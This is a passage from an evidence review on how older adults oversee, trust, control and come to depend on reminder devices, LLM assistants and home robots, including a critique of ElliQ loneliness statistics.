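Ho and colleagues attribute much of the problem to working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it for a few moments. Somebody with no clear picture of their medicine schedule has nothing to compare the computer's instruction with. Checking the instruction then adds to what they were already doing, so following it is easier. Poor working memory could also explain why older participants looked at the computer so often, since they would need to look again each time they forgot the information.

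If this is right, a failing machine should harm older people more than younger ones, and the harm should grow as the machine takes over more of the thinking. The more of the work a machine does, the more it helps when it is right and the worse people cope when it is wrong, because they have stopped following what is going on. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance* (Textor, 2020) tested the prediction about older people with a taxi-dispatching task.

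Textor gave younger and older adults three versions of an automated aid. The simplest analysed information for them, and the other two went further towards making the decision. When the aid failed, older people's performance fell no more than younger people's. Textor also describes a 2016 experiment that found no lumberjack effect, in which more automation leads to worse performance when it fails, among older people, perhaps because the task was too easy. Neither result fits the idea that declining working memory makes older people especially helpless when a machine fails.

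Textor also found the lumberjack effect only when the workload was low. This is consistent with Ho and colleagues' claim that a high workload is necessary for an age difference, because Textor found no age difference at either level. It also suggests that people may miss an assistant's mistakes even when they aren't busy.

A better-supported explanation is that older people are slower to learn how a particular machine goes wrong. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had to find faults on three machines, which produced 60%, 30% and 10% of the faults. With practice, younger people started checking the worst machine first, but older people did not. Similarly, *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* found that average trust in a self-driving car was about the same in both age groups, but younger adults lowered their trust more after the car failed.

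Slow learning of this kind is easier to help with than poor memory, because someone can tell the person what to expect. A note on the speaker could explain that the device reads from a timetable and can't tell whether anyone has taken the tablets. But none of these experiments tested such a note, and it wouldn't help someone who forgets it is there.

Catching many everyday mistakes also depends on memory for past events rather than working memory. Dispatching taxis requires holding several facts in mind for a few seconds, while knowing whether you took a tablet at breakfast requires remembering one dull event from hours ago and telling it apart from the same event yesterday. A person can be good at one and bad at the other. Laboratory studies of alarms provide little evidence about memory for past events, which mild cognitive impairment (a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves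 most daily independence intact) often affects.

### "Are you sure I have not taken it?"

A study in people's homes did involve this kind of memory. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Mathur and colleagues, 2027) describes an earlier deployment of a rule-based voice assistant, without a large language model, for people with mild cognitive impairment. Seven people with the impairment took part for 20 weeks, each with a care partner (a relative or friend who regularly helps them). The assistant reminded them during the day to take their medicine, asked whether they had taken it, and encouraged them to take it on time.

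The research team at first expected frequent conversation to be a sign of success, but they found in the logs that about 38% of all interactions came from misunderstandings. Users repeated or rephrased what they had said, or explained that the schedule had changed or that they used a pill organiser. Each attempt added to the number of interactions, so a household where the assistant kept failing could look like one where people enjoyed talking to it.

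Some users questioned the reminder itself. The team quotes one who asked, "Are you sure I have not taken it [..]? I think I have..." This is a good example of oversight. The person understood that the reminder meant a tablet was still due and saw that this conflicted with their own recollection. They asked what the reminder was based on rather than simply obeying or ignoring it, which is what a careful nurse would do with an instruction that looked wrong.

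The assistant could not answer because it had no evidence about the tablet. It worked from a schedule and matched what people said against a fixed list of requests. It was not connected to the pillbox and could not use the explanations people offered. The correct answer was therefore "I don't know." A designer who expected the question could have programmed even a simple assistant to say this and suggest looking in today's compartment.

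The 38% figure includes ordinary failures to understand speech or a request, so it isn't an error rate for the reminders. During the deployment, some people in these households challenged the assistant unprompted. But the account has no data on how often people who thought they had taken their medicine were right, so it is unknown how many wrong reminders they caught and how many correct ones they rejected.

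Better sensors only partly solve this problem. Honeywell's system tracked when people took their medicine and was supposed to remind them only once they had clearly forgotten. One woman complained that it had reminded her about a medicine she had taken half an hour earlier. She had taken it one minute outside the period the system allowed around the dose time. The system had worked as designed, but it looked wrong to her. At least one participant said she did not trust it.

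Zubatiy and colleagues are now installing an LLM-based assistant, called Robin, in the apartments of older adults who live independently in an assisted-living community. Residents talk to it through an Amazon Echo speaker. It checks in twice a day at times they choose, and it can use the community's activity schedule and a profile of their hobbies and preferences. If a resident disputes whether they took a tablet, Robin should be able to discuss it much better than the old assistant could. But none of the features described would let it detect whether the resident had swallowed the tablet, which the old assistant couldn't detect either.

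Greater fluency could make an assistant's mistakes harder to catch, since a confident explanation may persuade people without any new evidence. Pak et al. (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, give some reason to worry about this. They found that giving a decision aid a few person-like features changed how much both younger and older adults relied on it, but changed reported trust mainly among younger adults. A friendly manner may therefore affect how much older people rely on a device without affecting how much they say they trust it. This can be useful when the aid is reasonably reliable, and Pak et al. suggest adding such features to help people who make too little use of good advice.

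### When is it better to overrule a reminder?

Whether someone should trust their own memory over a reminder depends on how accurate each is. In an invented example, 10 of 100 reminders to take a pill are wrong because the person has already taken it. The person's memory is equally accurate whether the reminder is right or wrong.

| What the person does | Double doses | Missed doses | Total errors |
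|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys the reminder | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Follows a memory that is right 95% of the time | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Follows a memory that is right 90% of the time | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Follows a memory that is right 80% of the time | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Looks in the pillbox every time, and is right 99% of the time | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

If all errors are equally bad, a person should overrule the reminders only when their memory is more accurate than the reminders, which here means more than 90% accurate. A woman whose memory is right 80% of the time would double her errors by trusting it over the reminders. Telling older people to use their own judgement is therefore good advice for some and bad for others, even if they are the same age and use the same device.

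But the errors aren't equally bad, and the two strategies produce different kinds. Someone who always obeys never misses a dose and takes ten double doses. The woman with the 80% memory takes only two double doses but misses 18. If a double dose of her medicine is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a missed one, she does better to follow her memory after all, despite making twice as many mistakes. (Count each missed dose as 1 and each double dose as 2.25, and both strategies come to 22.5.)

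Whether an extra dose or a missed dose is worse depends on the medicine. With a vitamin tablet, both are trivial. A second injection of insulin can cause a dangerous fall in blood sugar, while a missed epilepsy tablet can bring on a seizure. So neither "if in doubt, take it" nor "if in doubt, leave it out" is safe for every medicine. A pharmacist can say in advance which rule suits each medicine, and a reminder system could include that advice in its reminders.

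Looking in the pillbox works better than every other strategy in the table because the box is a record that doesn't depend on the person's memory or the assistant's schedule. The person doesn't always need to look. Suppose the woman with the 80% memory obeys the reminder unless she thinks she has already taken the pill, and looks in the box only then. In 100 reminders, she will look about 26 times and make 2.3 errors. Nearly all of these will be double doses, on days when she forgot she had already taken the pill and so didn't look. For a medicine where a double dose is dangerous, she should look every time.

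The 99% is too high for some people. The box doesn't help if somebody filled it wrongly, if the person sometimes takes tablets straight from the bottle, or if they can't see into the compartments or aren't sure what day it is. Memory may also fail when it is most needed. If a man takes his tablet early because he is rushing to catch a train, the schedule has no record of it, and he is more likely than usual to forget that he took it.

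The calculation also assumes that people know how good their memory is, but someone whose memory is declining may be the last to notice. A care partner could roughly gauge that person's memory by checking the box every few days for compartments that are still full or already empty when they shouldn't be. This form of oversight takes much less time than a phone call every morning.

### When the assistant argues back

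Unlike an alarm, an LLM assistant can give reasons why the person is mistaken. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation in 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 at Kobe University in Japan. As far as the researchers know, it was the first experiment to combine such counterarguments with tests of older people's cognitive abilities.

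The participants judged two moral dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the switch dilemma, this means diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the footbridge dilemma, it means pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. Participants rated the sacrifice on a six-point scale from definitely inappropriate to definitely appropriate. The experimenter then showed them a video of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite side, with points from five perspectives. Participants read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again.

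About a third changed sides, 32% in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma. In both dilemmas, older participants changed sides more often than younger ones.

| | Younger adults who changed sides | Older adults who changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Switch dilemma | 13 of 56 (23%) | 29 of 74 (39%) |
| Footbridge dilemma | 18 of 56 (32%) | 30 of 74 (41%) |

There is some evidence of an age difference, mostly from the switch dilemma. Across both dilemmas, the age difference in changing sides was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). When Tamura and colleagues measured how far people moved along the scale, older participants moved significantly further in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma (p = 0.62). Older people were also more likely to change sides in the switch dilemma after the researchers adjusted for cognitive scores, confidence and experience with LLMs.

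Cognitive scores mattered only in the footbridge dilemma. Each participant had taken a standard intelligence test with ten parts. Among older people, the 30 who changed sides scored significantly lower than the other 44 on nine of the ten parts. The gaps were widest on abstract reasoning, such as working out what two things have in common. They were narrower on the two parts that measure working memory, which is another reason to doubt that working memory explains everything.

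There was no such link for the switch dilemma or among younger participants. Only one of the four tests was therefore positive, right at the usual threshold of p = 0.05. If cognitive ability made no difference, four independent tests would still produce at least one such result almost one time in five. A separate analysis of all 130 participants also linked lower scores to changing sides on the footbridge dilemma, but it used the same answers, so it adds less support than a new experiment would. Tamura and colleagues had not registered their predictions in advance and describe their tests as exploratory.

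Neither trust in AI nor previous use of LLMs detectably predicted who changed sides. People were more likely to change if they had found the judgement difficult and, in the switch dilemma, if they were less sure of their answer. Older participants were on average more confident than younger ones but still tended to shift their answers more. As in Sanchez's experiment, their stated attitudes were a poor guide to what they would do.

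The age difference may have other causes. Only 12% of the older participants had used an LLM before, compared with 84% of the younger ones, so some of the effect may come from novelty. The analysis included an adjustment for this, but it was unreliable because so few older participants had used an LLM and so few younger ones had not. The study also had no group that heard the same arguments from a person, and no group that simply answered twice. Some people near the middle of the scale might have changed sides anyway, especially with an experimenter reminding them of their first answer.

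Most importantly, trolley dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so the experiment measured how the advice influenced people, not whether it led them into error. Someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument may be thinking well, and Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that the changes need not be bad. To find out whether older people over-rely on an LLM, researchers would have to give them advice known to be wrong and count how often they follow it.

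Still, the set-up resembles the dispute over the tablet. A person has formed a view ("I think I have taken it"), and a machine argues fluently against it. The Kobe results suggest that some people will give way, particularly if they found the question hard. Unlike a trolley problem, the question of whether someone has taken a tablet has a correct answer. The person can look in the box before the discussion starts, so an assistant would help more by asking them to look than by arguing well.

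The experiment probably doesn't show the full effect an LLM could have. The arguments came from a 2024 version of ChatGPT, everyone on the same side got the same ones, and participants could not reply to them. The older participants were also unusually able, with an average IQ of 116, and none reported a history of dementia. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people with memory problems, who have the most reason to use a reminder.

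### Assistants that act

When an assistant books, buys or sends things, its user has a different kind of mistake to catch. Suppose a man has a hospital appointment on Tuesday and his assistant arranges a car for Thursday. If the assistant asks for approval first (level A2 on the action scale), the request prompts him to check the booking. If it books the car without asking (A3), he gets no such prompt and may find out only on Tuesday morning, when no car comes.

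The farm-vehicle experiment suggests older people might examine the requests quite carefully, since they kept checking alarms long after younger people had stopped. The medicine simulation suggests they might still approve a wrong booking if they couldn't remember the date of the appointment. Both predictions are guesses from old experiments with much simpler machines. Textor's most advanced aid only recommended decisions. The self-driving car acted by itself, but people's ratings of how much they trust a car don't show whether they would notice a wrong booking.

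There appears to be no published experiment in which older people supervised an LLM agent as it carried out tasks. Even in the Kobe experiment, participants watched a recording because the researchers thought older people would find it difficult to operate ChatGPT directly. So nobody knows what share of an agent's wrong proposals older users would notice before approving them, how long they would take to notice a mistake after the agent had acted, or how often they could undo it. Nobody knows whether poor memory or unfamiliarity with the technology would be the greater obstacle either, and the two require different help. Someone who forgets appointments needs the calendar entry read out with the request, while someone new to the technology may only need to learn how to cancel a booking.

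Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask people to manage a month of pretend appointments with an agent, plant ten wrong bookings among a hundred, and count how many the participants catch. Half of the participants could see the original appointment letter beside each request. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the difficulty comes from having to remember the appointment details.

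## How much do older people want an assistant to decide by itself?

An assistant that asks before every booking lets its user catch mistakes, but someone who has to approve everything may feel the assistant isn't worth having. In interviews and surveys, older people mostly say that a machine should do routine jobs on its own and that they should be able to stop it, though few of them had lived with such a machine when they were asked.

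### Asking first and acting unless stopped

*Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* (Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues, 2025) describes two settings between steering a robot by hand and leaving it to act entirely by itself. The robot can suggest an action and wait until the user agrees, or it can announce the action and go ahead unless the user objects. Asking first keeps the user aware of what the robot is doing, but gives them more questions to answer. Going ahead unless the user objects is less work for them, though the robot may seem to be taking over. The first setting is level A2 on the action scale, and the second is A3 because the robot doesn't need anyone's confirmation.

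Suppose a hallway sensor detects a thump at two in the morning, and an assistant concludes that an 83-year-old woman may have fallen. An assistant designed to ask first would say, "Have you fallen? Shall I call your son?" One designed to act unless stopped would say, "You may have fallen. I will call your son in 30 seconds unless you say stop."

| The woman's situation | The assistant asks first | The assistant acts unless stopped |
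|---|---|---|
| Awake and unhurt | She says no, and her son sleeps on. | She says stop, and her son sleeps on. |
| On the floor and able to speak | She says yes, and the call goes out at once. | The call goes out within 30 seconds. |
| Asleep in bed | The question wakes her, or she sleeps through it and nothing happens. | The warning wakes her, or she sleeps through it and her son gets a needless call. |
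| Unconscious on the floor | Nobody calls. | The call goes out after 30 seconds. |
| Confused | She may say no although she is hurt, or yes although she is fine. | She may say stop although she is hurt, or not realise that she has to say anything. |
| Slow to answer | Help waits for her answer, and may never come if the assistant stops listening. | The call may go out before she can stop it. |

Asking first and acting unless stopped give nearly the same result whenever the woman answers quickly and correctly. If she doesn't answer, an assistant that asks first does nothing, while one that acts unless stopped goes ahead. Neither setting protects her if she is confused and gives the wrong answer.

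When an assistant suspects a fall and asks whether to call the woman's son, it is usually better to treat silence as a yes. If one unanswered alarm in 50 is a real fall, the son gets 49 needless calls for each real one. That is worthwhile if leaving his mother on the floor is more than 49 times as bad as a needless call, and most families would probably say it is. The countdown can be longer if she needs time to find her hearing aid or work out what to say, because waiting two minutes instead of 30 seconds would matter little to someone who would otherwise lie on the floor until morning.

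The calculation depends on the detector, though, and changes if false alarms are as frequent as Hobbit's were. It also depends on the task. If the assistant asks whether to order a new kettle and nobody answers, the order can wait until morning. Similarly, participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture, often wanted the furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer, but welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full. A single setting for the whole device will therefore be wrong for some of its tasks.

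Surveys rarely measure how much older people want an assistant to decide by itself. In *UNRAQ*, a questionnaire study of 720 people, 273 of them aged 60 or over, participants rated calling a centre in an emergency among the highest of the robot's functions. But the statement they rated doesn't specify whether the robot should ask the person before calling.

### What older people say they want

Before its home trials, the Hobbit project surveyed 113 people with an average age of 76. Vincze and colleagues report that 72.6% agreed the robot should do what they ask for. Of the 110 who answered, 61.8% wanted it to be active at night, or 81.8% including those who "rather" agreed. Nearly everyone (96.4%) liked the idea of a robot that recharges itself, and 77.6% wanted it to remind them about medication.

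Some of these answers seem to conflict. Of the 113 people, 82 (72.6%) wanted the robot to do what they ask. Vincze and colleagues interpret this as support for a robot that does only what its user tells it, and warn that this matters for reminders, which the robot starts by itself. Yet 83 people wanted medication reminders, so at least 52 must have wanted both. They weren't necessarily being inconsistent. Someone who asked last week for a nine o'clock reminder can see it as the robot doing what they asked, even though an engineer would say the robot started it by itself.

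Interviews suggest a similar preference. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, Olatunji, Shim and colleagues (2025) showed the Stretch robot to 12 people aged 60 to 97, ten of whom had a cognitive or mobility impairment, or both. Participants wanted it to clean, recharge and look for hazards without being told each time, but they also wanted to be able to overrule it, veto its actions and stop it. During their visit of about two and a half hours, a researcher steered the robot with a game controller to imitate working voice control. People might want a stronger veto after seeing the robot fail.

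Ajaykumar and Huang (2023), in *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home*, interviewed 11 people aged 67 to 94 in their own homes and found more disagreement. Two would let a robot do anything it could. Three wanted some control over what it did. One of these three, a 74-year-old woman, already had to clear the floor for her robot vacuum cleaner, and didn't want a new robot to start by itself while her home was untidy or children were visiting. She would accept it doing so if it sensed a lot of dirt. Another 74-year-old wanted a robot to work only when she told it to, because she might be asleep in her chair when it came back.

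Participants set some limits for reasons unrelated to reliability. One man didn't want a robot to feed his dog, because feeding time was when he and the dog talked. Some participants would let a robot chop vegetables but not choose the ingredients. A single setting from "manual" to "automatic" could not capture these preferences, since the same person may want to delegate the chopping but still decide what goes into the meal.

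### An experiment on feeling in control

If people accept a machine that acts on instructions they gave earlier, they should feel more in control of a robot they have taught than of one that comes already programmed. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preserving Sense of Agency* with 21 people at an American university, 18 of them women and all aged between 18 and 34. Participants watched a 90-second video of a robot called Stretch, without using it themselves, and read descriptions of four versions of it. They then rated how much control, choice and responsibility they would feel with each.

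| Version of the robot | Predicted sense of control |
|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration, and it then acts by itself | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A hired professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

In the statistical model that Yang and colleagues fitted to the ratings, a robot the user had taught was rated 0.9 points lower if it acted by itself. If someone else had programmed the robot or was steering it, acting by itself made almost no difference. For people who trusted the outside professional, the predicted rating of the professionally steered robot rose to 2.6, about the same as for the robot they had taught themselves.

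The taught robot and the manufacturer's robot differed in more than who had programmed them. According to the descriptions, the manufacturer's robot could start chores without a command, and the user could take over the taught robot with a controller. Participants may have been reacting to either of these differences rather than to who had programmed the robot.

Preferences also depended on what could go wrong. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants preferred the two robots that act by themselves. For fetching medicine after surgery or making a snack for a child with allergies, they mostly ranked the robot they could steer highest and the manufacturer's robot lowest.

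An older person might well rank them differently. Steering a robot takes steady hands, good sight and patience, and even some of these young participants doubted they could do it well. Teaching it by demonstration may be hard for someone who can no longer do the chore. Ajaykumar and Huang suggest that programming a robot could help older people keep control, but note that researchers have hardly studied whether older people would want to program one.

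In one scenario, participants imagined being out of town while a robot played board games with their ill mother, and they most often preferred to steer the robot themselves. This shows what a son or daughter might want, but not whether the mother would like her child steering a robot around her home.

### Can anyone measure an older person's autonomy?

A sense of control is only one part of personal autonomy. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) divides autonomy into four dimensions, adapted from Miso Kim's review of how philosophy, psychology, medical ethics and feminism use the word. An also drafts a question for each dimension, but has not yet turned these questions into a tested questionnaire. The last column of the table adds a possible check on what people can actually do.

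| Dimension | What it means | An's draft question, in short | A possible practical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Making informed choices when using the assistant | Do users feel they can direct the conversation? | Have the assistant make a poor suggestion and see whether the person turns it down. |
| Goal-oriented | Using the assistant for one's own ends | Do users feel supported in reaching their health goals? | Ask the person for their goals and compare these with the assistant's prompts. |
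| Control | Managing how the assistant behaves and what it shares | Can users change its settings and responses? | Ask the person to switch off tomorrow's reminder without help. |
| Social responsibility | Fitting the assistant responsibly into life with other people | Are users aware of the wider social and ethical implications, and comfortable with them? | Ask visitors whether they know that the device is listening. |

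Separating these is useful because a person can lose one and keep another. The man whose daughter holds the key to his pill dispenser may still be pursuing his own goal of staying well, but he no longer controls the settings. A questionnaire that combined them into one score could hide that loss.

The first three dimensions look measurable, although feelings and abilities need separate tests. Someone may feel in control of a speaker because they have never tried to change anything on it. The question about goals has a similar weakness, because a person may feel well supported in pursuing a goal that their doctor chose.

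Social responsibility is a useful topic for research, but it is much harder to measure, and no one can score it yet. It includes questions such as how to balance talking to a device with seeing people, and how a device should behave in the shared rooms of a nursing home. An's draft question asks about awareness and comfort together, but a woman who learns that her speaker records her friends may become more aware and less comfortable. An found no studies that explicitly address this dimension in older people's use of conversational assistants for health.

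### When care seems to run by algorithm

Huang (2026), in *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults' Autonomy in Community Smart Care*, measured part of this. The study was in Hangzhou and Ningbo, two Chinese cities where community services use health monitors, emergency call devices and data platforms. "Perceived algorithmic care intensity" means how far a person feels that their care relies on automatic detection, reminders and recommendations, so two neighbours with the same sensor could score it differently.

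After 15 interviews to refine the wording, Huang surveyed 298 people with an average age of 72 who had used or encountered such services. They rated three statements about algorithmic intensity and four about whether they still felt in charge of their daily routines and care, all on a seven-point scale. People who saw their care as more algorithmic felt less in charge, by 0.36 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived intensity. The model accounted for only about 13% of the variation in autonomy between people. Because Huang fitted a straight line, the result doesn't show whether a little algorithmic care is harmless and problems begin only beyond some point.

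The survey cannot show that algorithms reduced anyone's autonomy, because it measured both at the same time. People who already feel managed by others may be quicker to notice automatic reminders. Poor health could also explain the link, since frail people tend to have more monitoring and less freedom. Huang asked participants about their health and chronic conditions, but the main analysis adjusted only for age, gender and education.

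Huang tested cause and effect more directly by randomly assigning 233 people, with an average age of 70, to read one of two descriptions of a care system. Those who read about the more algorithmic system expected less autonomy, averaging 3.66 on the seven-point scale compared with 4.06 for the other group. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the more algorithmic system would give the lower rating about 62% of the time.

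Random assignment means the descriptions caused this difference, but participants only imagined the system and did not use it. The descriptions also differed in how care was decided: the system's output shaped it in the more algorithmic version, while in the other the person and community staff decided mainly by talking. Participants may have objected more to losing this conversation than to the algorithm. If so, a service could keep its sensors and restore much of people's sense of control by having somebody discuss the results with them.

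Huang proposes two reasons why algorithmic care might reduce autonomy: people feel that the system decides for them, and they feel watched. One phrase from the interviews was "there are always eyes in the house". Digital literacy seemed to help only with the first. In the survey, the link between algorithmic intensity and feeling that the system decides was less than half as strong among people with high digital literacy as among those with low digital literacy, but the link with feeling watched was not detectably weaker. A plausible explanation is that people who understand a recommendation can treat it as advice, while a sensor keeps recording however well they understand it.

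### Helpful prompts and nagging

A proactive assistant is more likely than a quiet sensor to make people feel managed, because it interrupts them. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024) lists complaints from earlier research that proactive robots talk too much, threaten people's independence, and are rude, intrusive or patronising. Some users of ElliQ have also found its unprompted remarks surprising or annoying. But An describes older people who valued prompts to exercise, provided they could switch the prompts off.

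Irfan and colleagues held workshops with 28 Swedish-speaking people aged 65 and over, who watched a two-minute demonstration of a robot running on an LLM and discussed everyday situations. The participants wanted a companion robot to be active when they were alone, for example by asking follow-up questions about their worries, and to stay in the background when they had company.

A robot that stays in the background may still do just as much, however. In one of the situations, the robot listens quietly while the person plays a game with friends, then talks about the conversation afterwards. It doesn't interrupt anyone, but it has to record the friends as well as its owner, which is far more intrusive than waiting just as quietly in another room.

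The same prompt can also seem kind or bossy depending on what delivers it. In *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter (2026) had 13 people aged 60 to 70 sit in a virtual living room in Manchester for a single session. Each tried two of four assistants: a voice with no visible body, an Alexa speaker, a robot cat and a humanoid robot. All four had the same abilities. They answered questions about medicines and windows, but also spoke up unasked, for example about how often the person was going to the toilet.

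Pemberton and colleagues sorted the reactions into four roles by whether people would tolerate a relationship with the device and whether they felt it left them their autonomy. A pet offers company and leaves the person free, while a carer offers company but takes some control. A tool is useful without any relationship, and a warden supervises without one. Every device fitted two roles: the cat was a pet or a carer, Alexa a pet or a tool, the bodiless voice a tool or a warden, and the humanoid a carer or a warden. One woman compared the humanoid to a remote carer with her best interests at heart, but wanted it to be less "in your face". Another participant didn't want to feel "nagged".

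The framework explains why asking whether older people like proactive robots gives such mixed answers. A reminder to drink water may feel like concern from a carer but like an order from a warden. The framework is less precise than its four boxes suggest, because Pemberton and colleagues sometimes use "autonomy" to mean the machine's and sometimes the person's. The participants were also fairly young, and one session cannot show whether a robot that seems like a charming cat at first would seem like a warden after repeated reminders.

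### Should a robot keep prompting after a refusal?

Robot-mediated paternalism means a robot acting for someone's supposed benefit when that person may not know about the aim or agree with it. In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, which is about robots for disabled people, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) point out that the many people involved in designing a robot may disagree about what would benefit the user. A robot can therefore be paternalistic without anyone meaning to control the person who lives with it.

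Suppose a man is recovering from a hip operation, and his robot prompts him to walk to the kitchen and back four times a day. One morning he says no. There are good reasons for the robot to ask again. He may have meant "not now", or his pain may ease later in the day. He may even have told his physiotherapist to be strict with him. He can still refuse a second prompt, but if he spends several weeks in a chair, he could lose the strength to live alone and many of the choices that depend on it.

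But he has already answered, and if he is asked repeatedly, he may say yes only because he is tired of saying no. A physiotherapist who keeps asking can see that his knee is swollen, and will eventually feel awkward and stop. A robot can ask every ten minutes without feeling awkward, in a home he can't easily leave. He may eventually unplug it, which would also disable its fall alarm.

The disagreement is mostly about whose goal the robot is serving and whether anything has changed since he refused. A prompt at noon carries out his own decision if he chose the walking plan and agreed to one repeat, but it puts his daughter's wishes ahead of his if she chose the plan and he never liked it. It would help if the robot asked whether he meant "later" or "not today", and took "not today" as final. The MoveCare robots could postpone a visit when the person said it was a bad time. That works for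 "later", but someone who doesn't want the visits at all would have to keep postponing them.

This rule is harder to apply to someone who forgets that he has refused. Each prompt may seem new to him, so he may not feel nagged. But he also can't object that he has already said no four times, so the robot would need to count his refusals.

### After weeks with a robot

Nearly all these preferences come from people who answered a questionnaire, imagined a scenario or met a robot for a few hours. Huang's survey included people who used real services, but it recorded their feelings rather than their behaviour. The Hobbit home trials show that preferences can look different after three weeks.

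In the survey before those trials, most people wanted the robot to be active at night. Vincze and colleagues report that people who had it at home wanted it silent and dark while they slept, and found even its eyes and switch lights too bright. The two groups were different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. "Active" is also ambiguous, since someone may want a robot to respond if they fall at night but not to roll around or glow beside the bed.

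Hobbit's users also limited their time with the robot during the day. They tired of it after about two hours and sent it back to its charging station, although its battery lasted about eight. But their complaints about missing reminders and patrols suggest that they wanted the robot to do some things by itself, at times that suited them.

Because of the trials, Vincze and colleagues also recommended a separate physical button that cancels whatever the robot is doing and that the user can press without walking over to it. Such a button matters most for a robot that acts unless stopped, because that robot will go ahead if the stop command fails, as Hobbit's sometimes did.

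## Do older people come to depend on these assistants?

A stop button gives an older person control over an assistant only if they can manage without the assistant. Someone who depends on it may leave it running even when it annoys or misleads them. A person depends on an assistant if losing it would leave them worse off than before they had it, or unable to manage. Researchers have measured dependence far less often than they have asked older people whether they like their robots. The most useful evidence comes from small studies in Osaka, in which researchers lent people a robot and then took it away.

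### Three forms of dependence

Dependence can be practical, it can come from loss of skill, or it can be emotional. A satisfaction questionnaire captures none of these.

| Form | Example | What a study must measure | What to look for after removing the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical dependence: a task no longer gets done without the system | A man takes his tablets only when the speaker prompts him. | How often the task gets done, before and during use | Missed tablets, and whether he finds another way to remember |
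| Loss of skill through disuse | A woman once knew her medicine schedule by heart and no longer does. | Unaided performance, in users and in similar people without the device | Whether her unaided performance has fallen further than theirs, and whether practice restores it |
| Emotional attachment | A widower talks to his robot every evening and dreads losing it. | Loneliness, mood and contact with other people, before and during use | Distress, how long it lasts, and whether he ends up lonelier than before the robot came |

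Suppose a woman takes 70% of her tablets on time by herself and 95% with a talking reminder, and researchers remove the reminder after a year. If she goes back to 70%, she has lost a benefit, but the year of help did her no harm. If she falls to 50%, she is worse off than before she had the reminder.

Even that wouldn't prove that the reminder weakened her memory, which might have declined over the year anyway. The researchers would need to compare her with a group of similar people who never had the reminder. If that group also declined from 70% to 50%, the cause was ageing or illness, and the reminder had only hidden the decline from her family.

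A good study measures people before, during and after use, and compares them with people who had no device. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* describes a study of a companion robot called Kabochan that came close to this design. People with dementia in care homes spent eight weeks without the robot and eight with it, then repeated the cycle. If their mood rose when they had the robot and fell when they didn't, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. But the study's account leaves out how many robots were used and how they behaved.

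No published study appears to have tested loss of skill in this way among older people with home assistants. Most of the evidence is about loneliness, and ElliQ gets much of the publicity.

### What ElliQ does and who supplies it

ElliQ is a social robot that looks rather like a table lamp. Its upper part swivels towards the user and lights up when it talks. A camera and microphone help determine when it starts a conversation. It also offers music, video calls, memory games, exercises and health reminders, and can produce a weekly summary for a doctor. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. Its co-author Dor Skuler is chief executive of Intuition Robotics, which makes the robot.

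Users can lease ElliQ for $60 a month plus a $250 enrolment fee, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. Many get it free through pilot projects run by agencies for older people in several states. Family doctors, visiting nurses and Meals on Wheels have also distributed it.

AARP interviewed one user, Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old widow in Maryland with early-onset Alzheimer's disease. She says that since getting ElliQ she exercises more, remembers to take her ten medications and has met new people. She may well depend on it, since ten medications are a lot to track with a failing memory. But nobody has published how many doses she missed before she got ElliQ or how many she would miss without it now.

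### How one survey gave both 80% and 95.9%

Intuition Robotics surveyed 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, and 173 of them (62%) answered. Broadbent and colleagues report that 80% felt less lonely. Andruszkiewicz (2023) reports in *The Results Are In*, a post on the company's blog, that ElliQ reduced loneliness for 95.9%. Both figures come from the same 173 people and almost certainly from the same question.

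| Question | Who counts as a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do you feel less lonely when the robot is with you? | People who agreed or strongly agreed | 80% |
| Apparently the same question | Not stated; probably anyone who agreed at all | 95.9% |
| Is your quality of life better since getting the robot? | "Better" or "very much better" | 74% |
| The same question | Also "somewhat better" | 90% |

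Broadbent and colleagues give the quality-of-life figures at both thresholds, which shows how much the threshold matters. For loneliness, the journal article's 80% is about 138 people and the blog's 95.9% is about 166. The other 28 most likely chose a mild answer such as "somewhat agree", which only the blog counted.

Neither figure shows that users became less lonely. Users reported only once how they feel when the robot is with them. They could feel less lonely in those moments and still be as lonely overall as they were before. To find out whether ElliQ reduced their loneliness, the company would have had to measure it before delivering the robot.

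The people who answered had also used the robot on more days than those who didn't. If all 105 non-responders had disagreed, the 80% would drop to 50%. The true figure is probably in between, but the survey never reached people who gave up in the first month. ElliQ itself asked the questions, and some people may find it awkward to tell a friendly robot that it hasn't helped.

This evidence also concerns an older version of ElliQ. The company published the survey several months before it announced, in January 2024, that it had built generative AI into ElliQ 3.

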